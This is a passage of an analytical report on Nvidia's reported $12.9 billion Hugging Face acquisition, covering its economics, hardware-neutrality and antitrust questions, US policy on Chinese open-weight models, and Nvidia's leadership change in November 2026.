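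Fortune noted that companies that download a model usually run it on Nvidia GPUs, either in their own buildings or in a cloud. Hugging Face also sells hosting, which runs on Nvidia chips, so the purchase would bring Nvidia back into cloud computing about a year after it reportedly scaled that business down. Nvidia would also presumably learn early which models were becoming popular and what hardware people wanted for them, which would help it plan future chips.

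The price is small for Nvidia, which earns that much operating income in about 15 days at the October quarter's rate. Phillips called the deal financially immaterial and thought its value lay in a stronger position among open-source developers. To earn 10% a year on the purchase, Nvidia would need about $1.3 billion in extra annual gross profit, or $1.7 billion in extra sales at its current margin. Those sales would equal less than 0.4% of its annual revenue, or about $8,600 for each company that uses the site. A very small increase in demand for chips would therefore justify the deal, even if Hugging Face itself never made much money.

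By the same measure, Nvidia could cover the deal's price by winning a small share of the demand that might otherwise go to AMD, Google or Amazon. Fortune saw the deal as partly defensive because more open models would give customers an alternative to closed labs that are moving to other chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) put more weight on control, and described Nvidia as using its money to "tighten its grip" on the software and tools behind AI.

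The purchase also gives Nvidia a new reason to oppose restrictions on open weights. The Energy Mag reported that Nvidia warned that possible government limits on open-source AI and on models from China were a risk to the business. A ban on Chinese models would remove some of Hugging Face's most popular files. That reason can explain Huang's July post only if he was already considering the purchase. The agreement came 40 days after the post, so he may have been, but acquisitions can also move quickly when the seller makes the first approach.

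### A chip seller in charge of a neutral site

Hugging Face is useful partly because it doesn't make chips. AMD can publish a version of a model for its own GPUs there, and a developer can compare it with Nvidia's version. Nvidia would own the site where its competitors reach their customers, and it also has its own models to promote, which Phillips identified as a possible conflict of interest.

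Huang answered this in advance by promising that the site would stay open to every model builder, keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and never require developers to use Nvidia hardware. The promise obliges Nvidia to help its rivals, but a company that cared only about profit would have made it too. Hugging Face would lose much of its value if AMD's and Google's users left, and regulators would be unlikely to approve the deal without such a promise.

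The promise also leaves Nvidia room to favor its own products. The company looking for a model to sort its emails might find Nemotron near the top of the site's list and click a button that starts it on a rented Nvidia GPU, while an AMD version is listed three pages further down with older instructions. Nvidia would make the sale without anyone having required the company to use its hardware. The same could happen in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, if new features worked on Nvidia chips several months before they worked on others. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether such differences were deliberate or came from a shortage of engineers.

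MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* expected hardware neutrality to become the central issue in US and European reviews. In late October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals. Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that these questions run alongside a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Joe Biden. The department declined to comment.

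According to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of the same report, officials in the wider investigation are examining whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. They have also looked at its purchase of SchedMD, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open as well, so its treatment of SchedMD's users may be the best available guide to what it would do with Hugging Face. None of this shows that Nvidia broke the law, and such inquiries often end without a lawsuit.

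The allegation about scarce chips matters for Hugging Face because many hosting firms sell their services through the site and buy their GPUs from Nvidia. After the deal, they would depend on one company for both their hardware and many of their customers. Stan reported that Nvidia was also in talks to buy Reflection or invest more in it. The signatories of the July letter had warned against relying on a few large providers. If Nvidia buys both companies, it will own the main distributor of open models and one of the few American startups that build them.

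### What Washington decided about Chinese models

By mid-October, the administration had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation or put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over it, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of listing them in July. American companies could still download Kimi K3. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, described a narrower response made up of bans on government procurement, technical defenses at American labs and support for American open models. Anthropic, for example, had stopped users from editing the record of a conversation with Claude, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

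This is roughly what the signatories had asked for, but it is hard to give the letter much credit because the administration had shown the same restraint before it was published. In June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). That reason still applied in the fall. The letter may have made a ban look politically riskier at home, since more than 270 organizations had publicly opposed restrictions, but there is no direct evidence that it changed a decision.

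In November, the Commerce Department introduced a rule that threatened Chinese developers' access to advanced processors, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. The restrictions applied to some computing outside China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, had been due to release GLM-5.5 that month but might now have to wait until 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

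The result is closer to what Dario Amodei proposed in July than to what Huang wanted. Amodei had opposed a ban on open models and asked for tighter control of chips. Huang avoided a ban, which was the subject of his letter, but not the tighter chip controls, which the letter had left out. The new rule may hurt Nvidia in two ways. Chinese developers will rent fewer of its chips in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and they will release fewer of the free models that are supposed to raise demand for chips elsewhere. EconoTimes expected the delays to give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep their professional customers. The delays should also make it easier for Nemotron to compete, though Nvidia earns far more from chips than it could from Nemotron.

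### Eleven days under Colette Kress

Huang resigned around 12 November after reports about his personal conduct, and Kress became interim chief executive. Wheatley reported that Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told analysts on 17 November that the board had no intention of bringing Huang back. The board reinstated Huang six days later.

Nvidia continued to support open models in Huang's absence. Kress told analysts that it was "business as usual at Nvidia". According to TechPowerUp, Nvidia listed the Hugging Face agreement among the quarter's achievements in the results it released that day, and said the agreement would make intelligence "more open, capable and accessible", almost exactly Huang's phrase from September. It also promoted an open-source system for controlling AI agents and a version of Nemotron for scientists.

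Kress kept all of this, which is some evidence that open models weren't Huang's personal cause. It is weaker than the evidence that they were would have been if she had dropped any of it, because the results mostly described work done while he was in charge, Nvidia had already signed the Hugging Face agreement, and an interim chief executive in her first week had good reason to reassure investors that nothing had changed. Still, Nvidia didn't treat its open models as an embarrassment or an expense to cut once he had gone, which is what one would expect if the company as a whole thought they were good for business.
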